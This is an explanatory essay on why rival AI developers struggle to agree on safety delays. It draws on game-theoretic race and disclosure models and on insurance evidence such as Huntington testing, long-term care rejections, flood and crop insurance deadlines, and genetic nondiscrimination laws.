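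Developers could get closer to Buchanan and Tullock's position by making one deal cover many thresholds. Suppose A knows it will cross the first threshold before B and expects to lose 4 there. If A has an even chance of crossing each later threshold first, it expects to gain 1 from each, so it will sign a deal that covers more than four of them. If that chance is 55%, the deal must cover more than eight. At 60% or above, no number is enough. A's lead could easily last across the later thresholds if its AI models help build their successors.

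### Large prizes and confident founders

Some founders may like the gamble. Suppose a lab is equally likely to cross first or second, and that without a deal, crossing first is worth 30 to it and crossing second is worth 10. The deal changes these to 26 and 16, which raises the average from 20 to 21. A founder whose utility is the square of the amount cares most about the best outcome, which the deal makes worse. This founder would value the original gamble at (900 + 100)/2 = 500 and the deal at (676 + 256)/2 = 466, and so would refuse the deal.

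A winner-take-all contest for customers can make early signing easier, because the sales the leader loses by delaying may go to its rival. In the example so far, those sales went to no one. If all 10 move to B when A delays, the deal still leaves A 4 worse off after the result, but it now leaves B 16 better off. Before the result, either lab might be the one that gains 16, so both sign if each one's chance of leading is between 20% and 80%.

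A large enough prize makes agreement nearly impossible again. If the delay shifts business worth 100 to the rival while b stays at 6, the labs can agree only when A's chance is between 47% and 53%. The safety benefit is so small relative to the prize that almost any news about which lab is ahead prevents a deal. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further and argues that in a strictly winner-take-all race to human-level AI, the shared catastrophe cancels out of both sides' decisions, and fear of coming second makes each move early.

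Real markets may be less extreme, because customers can switch to a later product. In Gan's model, a head start therefore improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize but does not guarantee it. In his main scenario, a lab that is a year ahead of two equal rivals wins 55% of the time. If three labs race in that scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Gan took this figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and does not present it as an estimate. The chance falls to 49% if a head start matters half as much and rises to 81% if it matters twice as much.

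Labs may also disagree about the odds. If A and B each think they have a 70% chance of crossing first, each expects to lose 1 from the deal, so both refuse it, even though it would leave them 2 better off in total. A fixed payment agreed in advance can't help, because both labs would want to receive it. A test that shows who is ahead would settle the disagreement. If A is ahead, B could then pay A between 4 and 6. For overconfident labs that can pay each other, the result may therefore make the deal possible. The conditional payment of 5 would have worked before the test, because it gives each lab the same gain whatever it believes about its chances.

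### More than two labs, and labs outside the deal

Adding a third lab makes an early deal more attractive in one way, because each lab is less likely to be the one that has to delay. If b is 6, c is 10 and each lab is equally likely to have to delay, each expects to gain about 2.7 if all three sign. Once the result is known, the leader still loses 4 under the deal, but two other labs now gain 6 each and could compensate it together, if they can agree on how to split the payment.

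Each lab would do even better by letting the other two sign without it. It would gain 6 whenever one of them crossed first, which happens two-thirds of the time, and would never have to delay, so it would expect to gain 4. The two that signed would still expect to gain about 0.7 each, so they couldn't convincingly threaten to call off the deal.

The three labs could insist that the deal takes effect only if all of them sign. Buchanan and Tullock warned that when a decision needs everyone's consent, each person can try to claim the whole benefit of agreeing, because the others can't go ahead without them. Bargaining then takes a great deal of time and effort. Three labs might manage it, but a dozen labs in several countries would probably find it much harder, and the next evaluation result could arrive before they had finished.

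Some labs may never join on any terms. If there is a one in three chance that an outsider will release an equally dangerous AI model during the delay, b falls from 6 to 4, and two labs with even odds no longer sign. In Finus and Pintassilgo's treaty model, only three countries join even when they know nothing about their own positions, because countries outside the agreement still benefit from the members' cuts. That is one more member than when countries know their positions.

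### Can one lab's promise slow the others?

In the two-lab model, a lab's promise affects its rival only through the deal, but real rivals also react to what they see each other do. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed, which improves their chance of being first to reach human-level AI, and safety, which lowers the risk of disaster. The more firms there are, the larger the share each spends on speed. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching human-level AI now has a negative expected value for them.

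Wioletta Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had competed, so it may as well compete and hope to win.

In the Chicago model, if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down as well, and sometimes every firm ends up better off. This commitment doesn't require a rival's agreement, so it doesn't depend on the rival being unsure who is ahead. In terms of the two-lab model, the rival's reaction increases b. If A knew that its delay would make B more careful and so raise b from 6 to 11, A would delay after the result without any deal.

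Gan is less hopeful about what one lab can do. In his model, when two labs are racing equally and one slows down slightly, the other slows down too. With three labs, the other two slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what a surviving lab keeps without it. With four labs, the threshold is eight times. If the prize is smaller, the rivals speed up. In Gan's main scenario, a bigger cut by one of three labs does slow the others, but only part of the way.

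In the Chicago model, firms can shift resources between speed and safety, while in Gan's model, labs keep their safety spending fixed and choose only how much computing power to put into capability research. In both models, each competitor races harder when there are more of them. A particular company can't use either result to predict how its rivals would respond, so it would take a considerable risk by slowing down alone.

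Gan finds that three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates the engineering of AI systems to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule that set the same research effort for all three, at the level that maximises their joint value, would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. The total hazard is the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole period. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the total hazard by at least 0.083, while labs under the common rule accept it for a reduction of 0.0025.

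The labs in Gan's model are identical, so they resemble labs that don't yet know who is ahead. All of them would gain from the common rule, but each would gain more by breaking it while the others kept to it, so a voluntary pledge to go at the common speed would not last. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, one of Dziuda's co-authors, suggested that such pressure may be why some AI companies ask for industry-wide regulation, since a rule that binds everyone lets a firm be careful without falling behind.

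In late September 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. The accord has no penalties and sets no limit on how fast they develop AI. The audits may reduce the risk by improving safety work, but according to Gan's model the accord will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before by speeding up.

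## Does it matter who sees the results first?

A developer usually sees its own test results before anyone else does, sometimes months before, though the examples so far have assumed that everyone sees them at once. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) reviewed the rules and promises then in force and found that developers often shared information about capabilities only at deployment. OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 14, 2024 and published the model's system card, which reports its safety tests, on August 8. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* says that outsiders know little about how far companies have automated their own research, because much of the best information stays inside the companies.

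This delay causes a different problem from the Hirshleifer effect. When a result is public, the leader has lost its reason to sign and everyone can see why. When only one developer has seen the result, the others have to wonder why it offers or refuses to sign, since either choice may reveal what it knows.

### How an insurance pool unravels

Suppose five members of an insurance pool each face a possible loss of 100, with chances of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50%. Each member knows its own chance, but the insurer can't tell them apart and has to charge them all the same premium. Each will pay up to 1.2 times its expected loss, so the safest member will pay up to 12 and the riskiest up to 60.

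The members' average expected loss is 30, so the insurer starts with a premium of 30. The two safest members, who will pay only 12 and 24, leave. The remaining three have an average expected loss of 40, so the insurer raises the premium to 40, and the member with a 30% chance, who will pay only 36, leaves too. The last two have an average expected loss of 45 and will pay 48 and 60, so they stay.

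This is adverse selection, in which a pool tends to attract those who privately know they will draw on it and lose those who know they will not. All three members who left wanted insurance, and the safest would have paid 12 for cover that costs 10 to provide.

If none of the five members knew its own chance of a loss, each would expect to lose 30 and would pay up to 36 for cover, so all five would stay insured at a premium of 30. If the members and the insurer all knew everyone's chance, the insurer could charge them 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and all five would still buy. The riskiest member would then pay five times as much as the safest, and all of them would have liked to insure against that before anyone knew the chances. Three members end up uninsured only when each knows its own chance and the insurer does not.

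George Akerlof described this process in 1970, using the market for second-hand cars. Sellers know which cars are bad and buyers don't, so buyers will pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, which makes the average car on the market worse. Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1976 that competing insurers can separate safe customers from risky ones by offering full cover at a high premium and partial cover at a low one. Safe customers choose partial cover because they would rather bear some risk than pay for other people's, so they end up with less insurance than they want. In some cases, no stable set of contracts exists. Economists have found adverse selection in some real insurance markets but not in others.

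### What an offer to sign reveals

In the earlier model of two labs, a delay is worth 6 to each lab, but the first lab to cross the threshold also loses 10 from it. A therefore signs if its chance of crossing first is below 60%, and B signs if A's chance is above 40%.

Suppose now that A's chance is equally likely to be 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90%. If neither lab knows which, both use the average of 50% and sign. If both know, they sign only when A's chance is 50%.

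If only A knows the odds, it is willing to sign when its chance is 10, 30 or 50%. B can work this out, so when A offers to sign, B concludes that A's chance is 30% on average and its own is 70%. B would then expect to lose 1 from the deal, so it refuses. The labs never reach an agreement, even when the odds are even and both would gain from one.

| Who knows A's chance of crossing first | Cases in which the labs sign, out of five |
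|---|---|
| Neither lab | 5 |
| Both labs | 1 |
| Only A | 0 |

A deal to delay appeals most to a lab that expects to be behind, so rivals have reason to be suspicious of whoever proposes it. If A refuses to sign, B learns that A's chance is 70% or 90% and may respond by rushing, like the participants who fell behind in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. To avoid this, a leader could keep negotiating with no intention of signing.

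The earlier solution, a payment of 5 from whichever lab crosses second, also works here because B then doesn't need to care what A knows about its position. The payment also helps if only A knows how dangerous the technology is. Each lab then gains the safety benefit minus 5, so A wants the deal exactly when it is good for B too. A could still mislead B about how much the delay costs.

### Information in a race without an agreement

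What the labs would do without a deal also depends on what they know. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, its AI succeeds with probability 0.8 and causes a disaster otherwise.

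Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team values a rival's success at 1 minus the teams' enmity, so at an enmity of 1 it considers losing the race as bad as a disaster. The higher µ is, the more capability matters compared with cutting corners.

The following table gives the chance of disaster for two teams, worked out from the paper's formulas.

| Enmity | µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
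|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When enmity is 1 and µ is 2, an ignorant team that lowers its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by half a point. But it would have won half the time anyway, and each of those wins now carries an extra one-point risk of disaster. At full safety the gain and the loss cancel, so neither team lowers its safety.

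A team that knows only its own capability cuts safety if it is weak, because it probably can't win otherwise. The winner is therefore dangerous only when both teams are weak. When the teams also know each other's capabilities, the danger comes from a narrow gap between them, because a leader with a rival just behind it will take risks however capable both of them are.

Ignorance is the safest arrangement in every row, but the risk can still be high. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, the chance of disaster is 60% under ignorance and 67% under each of the other two arrangements.

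Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that ignorance was close to the real situation, because research groups knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. A developer that regularly evaluates its models knows much more. The teams in this model also have no agreement to sign. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged that keeping capabilities secret could damage trust and so make agreements harder to reach, but their figures don't include this effect.

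The assumption that the highest score always wins matters a great deal. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager kept most of the model but allowed for luck. They called a race decisive if a small lead in performance greatly raises the chance of winning. On their scale, a lead of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning when decisiveness is 5 and 88% when it is 20.

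Ignorance is still at least as safe as private knowledge in their model, but public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only if the race is highly decisive. In the paper's main example, the threshold is a decisiveness of about 6, at which a lead of 0.1 wins roughly 65% of the time. In a less decisive race, two states that know they are close have little to gain from skimping on safety, and a state that knows it is far behind has no reason to take the risk.

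Emery-Xu and his co-authors illustrate the danger of private knowledge with the missile race of the 1950s. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were producing missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force already believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build missiles of its own. By 1961, when the Americans discovered their mistake, they had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four.

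The launch of Sputnik, also in October 1957, had a similar effect for a different reason. It was a public demonstration that could not be a bluff, and it showed the Americans that they were narrowly behind. They gave new priority to their delayed satellite programme and launched a satellite four months later. These cases fit the model, but the paper uses them as illustrations. A model that predicts racing after both a bluff and a genuine demonstration is hard to test with a handful of examples.

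A race may also become more decisive as it goes on. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb, and it spent heavily to get one sooner. If AI follows the same course, publishing comparative test results could calm developers while the way forward is unclear but provoke them once it is clear.

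### Why a rival may distrust a warning

A lab that finds a serious danger might warn its rivals. But a lab that is behind would benefit from frightening the leader into a delay, so the leader has reason to doubt such a warning.

In the two-lab model, suppose B knows it will cross the threshold first. It will sign only if the delay is worth more than 10 to it. B thinks the delay is worth 6, and A then reports a test result that, if true, would raise this to 12. If B believes the value is still 6 when A is exaggerating, it must be more than two-thirds sure that A is honest before it will sign.

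*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, studies this problem with two competing labs. Each lab has a private system for detecting dangers, and decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other lab. The labs fear losing their position in the race, so they set the risk threshold for acting so high that even compelling warnings do not lead to coordinated safety work. The paper calls this a hysteresis trap, after hysteresis, the tendency of a system to stay in its old state after conditions have changed.

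Labs in this model can also choose which evidence to show. A lab that shows only the most alarming evidence undermines trust in everything it shares. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify it, so it is least persuasive when one lab is far ahead and has found a danger that nobody else can reproduce.

Labs may still withhold warnings even when the evidence can be checked. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, assumes that warnings are always true and that everyone knows this. In his model, a public warning helps defenders fix the danger, for instance by patching software, but it also suggests to a rival that the lab has made progress and may be worth chasing. Advanced labs stay silent more often because they have more to lose from being chased.

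In Ding's main example, 70% of the labs that find a danger are advanced. Only 18% of the advanced labs issue a warning, compared with 28% of the others. A rival that sees a warning therefore thinks there is a 60% chance that it came from an advanced lab, and speeds up 61% of the time. Larger rewards for warnings lead more labs to issue them, but can also make the rival speed up more often. With a large enough reward, the rival speeds up after every warning, and the warnings raise the overall risk of an accident.

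Outcomes in the same example improve if labs can also report confidentially to the defenders. Nearly a third of labs of each kind then report the danger, and the rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings. Accident risk falls by 0.16 percentage points, which is still small but more than six times the reduction without confidential reporting. Confidential reporting works here because defenders learn about the danger without the rival learning about the lab's standing, which would provoke it to speed up. Pistillo and Stix similarly recommended that developers tell government AI safety institutes about the precursors of dangerous abilities as soon as internal tests find them.

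Ding's motivating example is Anthropic's April 2026 warning about Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI's chief executive described the warning as "fear-based marketing", and public records don't show whether it changed OpenAI's plans. Anthropic also published some of the model's benchmark results, so rivals did not have to infer Anthropic's progress from the warning alone.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* is even more pessimistic. It models a winner-take-all race in which a limited but real disaster, which nobody could dismiss as exaggeration, does little to slow the competitors unless it leads to new liability rules or an agreement to share the winnings. The disaster can even speed up a competitor that thinks it is more likely to win than its rival.

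### When silence gives the answer away

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that if people can prove their private information at no cost, almost everyone will disclose it, because others will treat silence as bad news.

If the five insurance members can prove their chances of loss, the safest does so and gets a premium of 10. The insurer then knows that anyone who stays silent has at least a 20% chance, so the member at 20% proves its chance too, rather than be charged the average for the remaining four. The members at 30% and 40% follow for the same reason. Only the riskiest gains nothing by speaking, and the insurer can infer its chance from its silence. All five therefore buy insurance at premiums that match their risk.

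The two labs can benefit in the same way. When A's chance of crossing first is 50%, A can show B the evidence and both will sign. This lets the labs make the one deal in five that they would otherwise have lost.

Silence is sometimes hard to interpret. A lab may say nothing because its tests have not finished, because proof would be expensive, or because proof would reveal too much. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) adapts an example in which two countries dispute some territory. One offers a small share because it thinks the other's army is probably weak. The other is strong and could prove it by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors would also discover a weak point open to surprise attack. It therefore keeps them out, and the two fight a war that harms both. A developer might similarly worry about what else a rival would learn from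 testing its best model.

Being able to prove something can also leave a party worse off. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) gives an example in which an AI system knows whether a defender is strong or weak and can tell a potential attacker. When the defender is strong, the AI has every reason to reveal it, because the attacker will then stay away. The attacker can therefore take silence as a sign of weakness, and on average the defender does worse than it would with no AI at all. The defender would be better off if the AI had committed to silence before learning the defender's strength. A developer that intends to keep its results private has the same reason to announce that policy before it runs the tests. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) likewise finds that a party able to disclose hard evidence in some cases does worse than if it had none.

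### Revealing information only to those who commit

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose making disclosure part of the deal. Each party commits to reveal its information and do its share if the others have committed to do the same. It also commits to punish any party that has not, and to reveal nothing to that party. The strong country could then admit inspectors only after its opponent was bound to accept a fair split and not to attack the weak point.

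DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that parties using such rules can achieve any feasible outcome that leaves each of them at least as well off as it would be if the others punished it, so private information need not make the outcome inefficient. They designed the rules for computer programs that can read one another's code. To avoid an endless loop in which each waits to see what the other will do, each program cooperates unconditionally with some small probability.

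These rules require parties to make unbreakable commitments and to verify each other's. DiGiovanni and Clifton say neither today's human institutions nor today's AI systems can do this. The rules also can't make a reluctant leader sign. If A knows it will cross the threshold first, B can punish A's refusal only by withdrawing its own promise to delay, which is already worthless to A. To get A to sign, the labs would need a payment or a stronger threat.

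*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) suggests a way to limit what a party gives up by disclosing information. An AI agent would inspect the information inside secure hardware, which would delete it if the parties failed to agree. This addresses a problem Kenneth Arrow identified, which is that a buyer wants to see information before paying for it but has no need to pay after seeing it. Attackers have extracted secrets from such hardware, for example by measuring how long its operations take, so rival developers might hesitate to rely on it. A trusted evaluator working inside each company might be more practical.

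### Everyone ignorant, everyone informed, or one side informed

The best arrangement varies between models, partly because the parties can make a deal in only some of them.

| Model | Best arrangement | Worst arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Five-member insurance pool | Nobody knows the chances | Each member knows only its own |
| Two labs considering a delay | Neither lab knows who is likely to lead | Only one lab knows |
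| Armstrong and colleagues | Nobody knows any capability | Public knowledge when enmity is high, and sometimes private knowledge when it is lower |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Nobody knows any capability | Public knowledge if the race is highly decisive, otherwise private knowledge |
| *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* | Rivals can nearly verify a warning themselves | Rivals have to take a warning on trust |
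| Ding | Defenders learn of the danger and the rival does not | A large reward for public warnings |
| DiGiovanni and Clifton | Everyone is informed after committing | Each party keeps its information to itself |

In the models with a deal, private knowledge leads to such poor outcomes because the uninformed party must guard against the worst explanation for an offer. It therefore rejects some agreements that would have benefited both sides, and the informed party can't correct the mistake without proof. When both sides know the results, the only deals lost are those that would have left one side worse off.

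Ding's model is an exception because the defenders don't have to bargain with anyone. They only need to know what to fix, so leaving the rival uninformed does no harm.

Two developers that want to commit before the results are known should therefore sign before either sees its own results, which may happen months before publication. If they miss that date, they should usually exchange evidence before they negotiate. The main exception is a close and highly decisive race, where learning how close they are could lead both to cut corners before they sign anything.

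## What do insurance markets show about signing before the risk is known?

Insurers have long dealt with customers who learn something about their risk before they buy, and economists have good records of what those customers knew and did. Most of this evidence concerns adverse selection, where the customer knows something that the insurer doesn't. The Hirshleifer effect is different because it can end insurance even when everyone learns the news at the same time. Both problems leave people without cover, so they are easy to confuse.

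### Two problems in one example

*Measuring Ex Ante Welfare in Insurance Markets* (Hendren, 2020) gives an example in which everyone has $30 and will lose between $0 and $10, with every amount equally likely. People are risk-averse, with a utility of −1/(2c²), where c is the money they have left. Before knowing their own loss, each person would pay up to $5.50 for full cover. The average claim is $5, so each policy creates 50 cents of value.

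Now suppose people learn their losses before they can buy insurance. Someone who will lose $8 will pay up to $8 for a policy, and someone who will lose nothing will pay nothing. An insurer that can't tell them apart and charges $5 attracts only people who will lose more than $5. These buyers cost it $7.50 on average, so the market unravels like the five-member pool until no one is left.

Letting the insurer see everyone's loss would not help. It would charge $8 to a person about to lose $8, so everyone would end up with what they would have had without insurance. The 50 cents is gone whether or not the insurer can see the losses, which makes this a pure case of the Hirshleifer effect, where the cause is the news itself rather than the insurer's ignorance.

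Real customers learn only part of their risk and would still like to insure the rest, but adverse selection can destroy that cover too. One way to tell adverse selection from the Hirshleifer effect is to ask what would happen if the insurer learned everything the customer knows. Any cover that would come back was missing because of adverse selection. The Hirshleifer effect would remain if people could then buy only at prices that reflect the news, because they would have liked to insure against those prices before the news arrived.

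### A test result that only the customer sees

Huntington disease is an inherited brain disorder that usually appears between the ages of 30 and 50 and leaves people needing years of care. A child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the mutation that causes it. Since 1993, a genetic test has been able to show almost for certain whether the child will develop the disease.

*Genetic Adverse Selection* (Oster, Shoulson and colleagues, 2009) used this test to study long-term care insurance, which pays for nursing homes and care at home. It followed 1,001 people in the United States and Canada who had a close relative with the disease, showed no symptoms and had not taken the test when they joined the study. Interviewers returned about every nine months, and roughly a tenth of the participants took the test during the study. The comparison group came from a national survey of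 older Americans.

| Group | Chance of developing the disease | Share with long-term care insurance | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General population | About 0% | 9.9% | 5,980 |
| At risk, untested | About 50% | 24.8% | 2,436 |
| Tested, carries the mutation | About 100% | 49.2% | 71 |
| Tested, does not carry it | About 0% | 18.8% | 32 |

The insurance applications the researchers reviewed asked about diagnosed illnesses but not about genetic risk or family history. A healthy carrier could therefore buy at the ordinary price without lying. Most people could expect to get back 82 cents for each dollar they paid. A 40-year-old with a 50% risk could expect $2.40, and a known carrier nearly $4.

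This is adverse selection. Bad news made people more likely to sign because the insurer did not know about it. Before testing, people who later took the test were about as likely to own insurance as other people at risk, which suggests that those who tested positive bought it because of the result.

The comparison between the two tested groups is the cleanest, because chance decides who inherits the mutation, but it also has the smallest sample. The observations for the Huntington families are interviews, so the number of people is even smaller. Oster and colleagues also had to infer the test results from later symptoms and from what participants said about their own chances. After they adjusted for age, income and other differences, the gap between carriers and non-carriers had a p-value of 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The gap between untested people at risk and the general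 population is much better established.

About half of the known carriers had no policy, which is odd because a policy returns four dollars for every dollar of premium. They may have expected Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes, to pay for their care, or wrongly assumed that insurers would refuse them.

Huntington disease is far too rare to threaten the market by itself, so Oster and colleagues simulated a single insurer facing a growing number of customers who know they will need care. At first the insurer raises its price slightly and still sells to everyone. Once these customers exceed about 2.5% of the population, it sells only to them, at a much higher price. Under a different assumption about demand, this threshold is 5%. In 2009, the researchers estimated that existing tests could identify only about 0.1% of people as high-risk. The simulation is much more speculative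 than the ownership figures, but it shows that a small share of informed customers may be enough to make an insurer stop serving everyone else.

Beyond the tipping point, showing genetic test results to the insurer would help people at low risk, who could buy insurance again, without hurting people at high risk, who already pay the full price. Below it, keeping the results secret transfers money from people at low risk to people at high risk. Oster and colleagues treat this transfer as a question of fairness between the two groups, but for someone who has not yet taken the test, it is insurance against a bad result. Showing the results to the insurer would end that insurance, a loss known as the Hirshleifer effect.

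### Why insurers turn whole groups away

American insurers refuse to sell long-term care policies at any price to anyone who has had a stroke, even though most of these people will not enter a nursing home soon and an insurer could charge them more. Hendren (2013), in *Private Information and Insurance Rejections*, argues that they know too much about their own risk. The insurer can read their medical records, but it can't easily find out whether a daughter will move in to help or how hard the patient will work at physiotherapy.

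He explains this with a condition under which no policy can stay on the market. Someone with a 20% chance of a loss has odds of 0.25. Any policy that attracts this person will also attract everyone at greater risk. If the whole group has an average chance of 30%, its odds are about 0.43, so a policy that breaks even costs this person 71% more than their own risk justifies. They will accept only if money would be worth at least 71% more to them after the loss than before it. If they are moderately cautious and the loss would cut their spending by 10%, money would be worth only about 37% more, so they will decline.

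If this happens at every level of risk, no one can buy insurance. It can happen at every level only if some applicants are almost certain to have a loss. In the five-member pool, where the highest chance of a loss was 50%, the two riskiest members could still buy insurance.

To test this, Hendren used interviews from 1993 to 2008 in the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans. Respondents estimated the chance that they would enter a nursing home within five years, that their health would limit their work within ten, and that they would live to a certain age. Hendren checked whether their answers predicted what happened, after controlling for everything an insurer would use to set a price. He used insurers' confidential guidelines to separate people insurers would accept from those they would refuse. For long-term care, the guidelines covered 18 of the 27 largest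 companies.

The answers predicted events in all three markets among people whom insurers would refuse, but he could not detect any private knowledge among those whom insurers would accept. He then estimated how much more than the fair price for their own risk people would have to be willing to pay for a market to exist.

| Insurance | Extra that refused applicants would have to pay | Extra that accepted applicants would have to pay |
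|---|---|---|
| Long-term care | 82% | 16% |
| Disability | 66% | 7% |
| Life | 42% or 43% | 35% |

None of the figures for accepted applicants is statistically different from zero. The evidence is strongest for long-term care, where earlier research suggests that most 65-year-olds would not pay more than 60% extra. For disability insurance, estimates of how much extra people would pay range from 46% to 109%, so requiring 66% extra might or might not close the market. For life insurance, the difference between accepted and rejected applicants is too small to distinguish from chance.

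Long-term care insurers also refuse everyone over 80, however healthy. Hendren found that healthy people's predictions of whether they will need care start to be informative at about that age, and that a healthy 81-year-old's predictions are about as informative as those of a 70-year-old who has had a stroke. The samples at each age are too small to prove that this explains the cutoff, but the match seems unlikely to be a coincidence.

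This is adverse selection at its most severe. Researchers who compare customers with and without policies will miss it, because the people with the most private information never become customers. A record of the agreements AI developers have signed would have the same gap, because it would leave out the deals that someone's private test results prevented.

The refused applicants could have bought insurance before the stroke, but being able to sign early was not enough to make most people buy it. In the long-term care sample, 14% of the people insurers would accept had a policy, as did 10.5% of those they would refuse. Hendren does not know whether the rest could not afford a policy or did not want one.

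### What people would have paid before they knew

A government can judge whether insurance is worth subsidising by comparing what people will pay for it with what their claims cost. But if people already know part of their risk, this comparison leaves out what they would have paid to insure that part before they knew it. In the $30 example, a rule that insured everyone would appear to create no value if economists measured demand after people had learned their losses. If they measured it beforehand, they would find that the rule creates 50 cents of value per person.

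Hendren corrects for this by estimating how much more an extra dollar is worth to people who end up wanting insurance than to people who don't. He bases the estimate on how much more the first group will pay for cover and an assumption about how risk-averse people are. The basic method requires buyers and non-buyers to have similar incomes, since people may also be willing to pay more because they are richer.

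He applied it to subsidised health insurance in Massachusetts, for people with incomes about one and a half times the federal poverty line. Without subsidies, this market would have unravelled, partly because of adverse selection and partly because hospitals treat uninsured people even when they do not pay.

The best premium was $1,581 based on observed demand, with 41% of people buying, but $1,117 based on what people would have wanted before learning anything about their health, with 54% buying. Requiring everyone to have insurance would lose $45 by the usual measure, but people would have paid $169 for this requirement before learning about their health. The requirement remains worthwhile as long as people's coefficient of relative risk aversion, a standard measure of caution, is above about 1.7 (Hendren's main example uses 3).

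The correction also changes how the subsidy compares with other public spending. When 30% of people have insurance, observed demand implies that a further dollar of subsidy is worth $1.20 to recipients, about the same as a dollar of tax credits for people on low incomes. It is worth $1.80 if its value is measured before people learn their risk.

In Hendren's study, adverse selection helps explain why the market needs a subsidy. The Hirshleifer effect, for which Hendren cites Hirshleifer's 1971 paper, explains why observed demand makes the subsidy look less valuable than it is. But nobody asked these people what they would pay before they knew anything about their risk, so the $169 is an indirect measure of the lost insurance that depends on the assumed risk aversion.

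### Deadlines and waiting periods

Insurers and governments have also written rules that stop people from waiting for news before they sign.

A new policy from the US National Flood Insurance Program normally takes effect 30 days after purchase. Congress extended the wait from five days to 30 in 1994. During the Mississippi floods the year before, owners downstream could buy insurance while the high water was still moving toward them.

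The exceptions help show what the rule is for. Coverage starts without a wait when a lender requires flood insurance for a new mortgage, and after only one day when a revised map has recently put a building in a high-risk zone. In those cases, a loan or a map prompted the purchase, and probably not the sight of a rising river.

The owner downstream has no private information, since the government can watch the river too. But the programme sets its price in advance, so people who can see the water coming buy at a price meant for ordinary years. This has the same effect on the pool as private information. If the price rose with the river, the premium would be close to the cost of the damage, and the owner would have lost the chance to insure against the flood. The waiting period protects the programme from late buyers and gives owners a reason to buy in a dry month. It works less well against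 dangers that build slowly, such as a deep snowpack that will melt in the spring.

Federal crop insurance has a deadline instead. For corn and soybeans in most of the Midwest, farmers have to sign up by March 15, before they plant. The main risk is that farmers will wait to see how wet the soil is or what the seasonal forecast says, and then insure only in years that look bad. In 1994 Congress moved the deadlines for spring crops 30 days earlier so that farmers would have less of this information when they decided.

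A crop policy renews automatically unless the farmer cancels it, and the deadline for cancelling is usually the same as the deadline for buying. By June, farmers therefore can't drop their insurance because their crops look promising, or buy it because their crops are dying. The government also pays more than half of the average premium, which keeps farmers with good prospects in the pool. Without the subsidy, many of them might respond to the deadline by going uninsured.

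When a hurricane approaches, insurers stop selling new policies and stop increasing the cover on existing ones. Citizens, Florida's state-backed insurer, does so when forecasters issue a tropical storm or hurricane watch or warning for any part of the state. Everybody can see the same forecast, and regulators do not let insurers set a new price every few hours. Even if they did, an insurer could not rely on premiums from customers whose houses escaped damage to cover the other customers' claims, because a single storm can damage thousands of houses.

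Suspending sales of new policies when a storm appears is the closest everyday parallel to refusing to insure a house that lightning has already struck. It protects insurers from people who buy only after hearing about the storm, but homeowners who waited can't get cover. People who bought in the winter stay insured because the insurer isn't free to cancel their policies whenever a storm appears.

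### Hiding genetic tests from insurers

Governments cannot stop people from learning about their genes, so they instead bar insurers from using genetic test results.

In the United States, the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 bars health insurers from using genetic information, including family history, to decide whom to cover or what to charge. It does not apply to life, disability or long-term care insurance, though some states go further. Since 2020, Florida has barred insurers in those three markets from using genetic test results.

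Canada's Genetic Non-Discrimination Act of 2017 makes it a crime to demand a genetic test, or the results of one, as a condition of any contract. Canada's Supreme Court upheld the act five to four in 2020. Britain relies on a code agreed between the government and the insurance industry. Under the code, insurers may ask for predictive test results only for Huntington disease, and only when the application is for more than £500,000 of life insurance. In Australia, an industry moratorium has covered smaller life insurance policies since 2019, and the government introduced a bill in November 2025 to put a ban into law.

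These rules protect people from reclassification risk, the risk that new information about a person will raise the price of their future insurance. Someone who might carry a dangerous mutation can take the test, get medical help and still buy cover at the ordinary price. The drawback is adverse selection, because buyers know their test results while insurers must set prices without them. The British exception for large life insurance policies therefore makes sense, since a person who expects to die young has the most to gain from a large policy.

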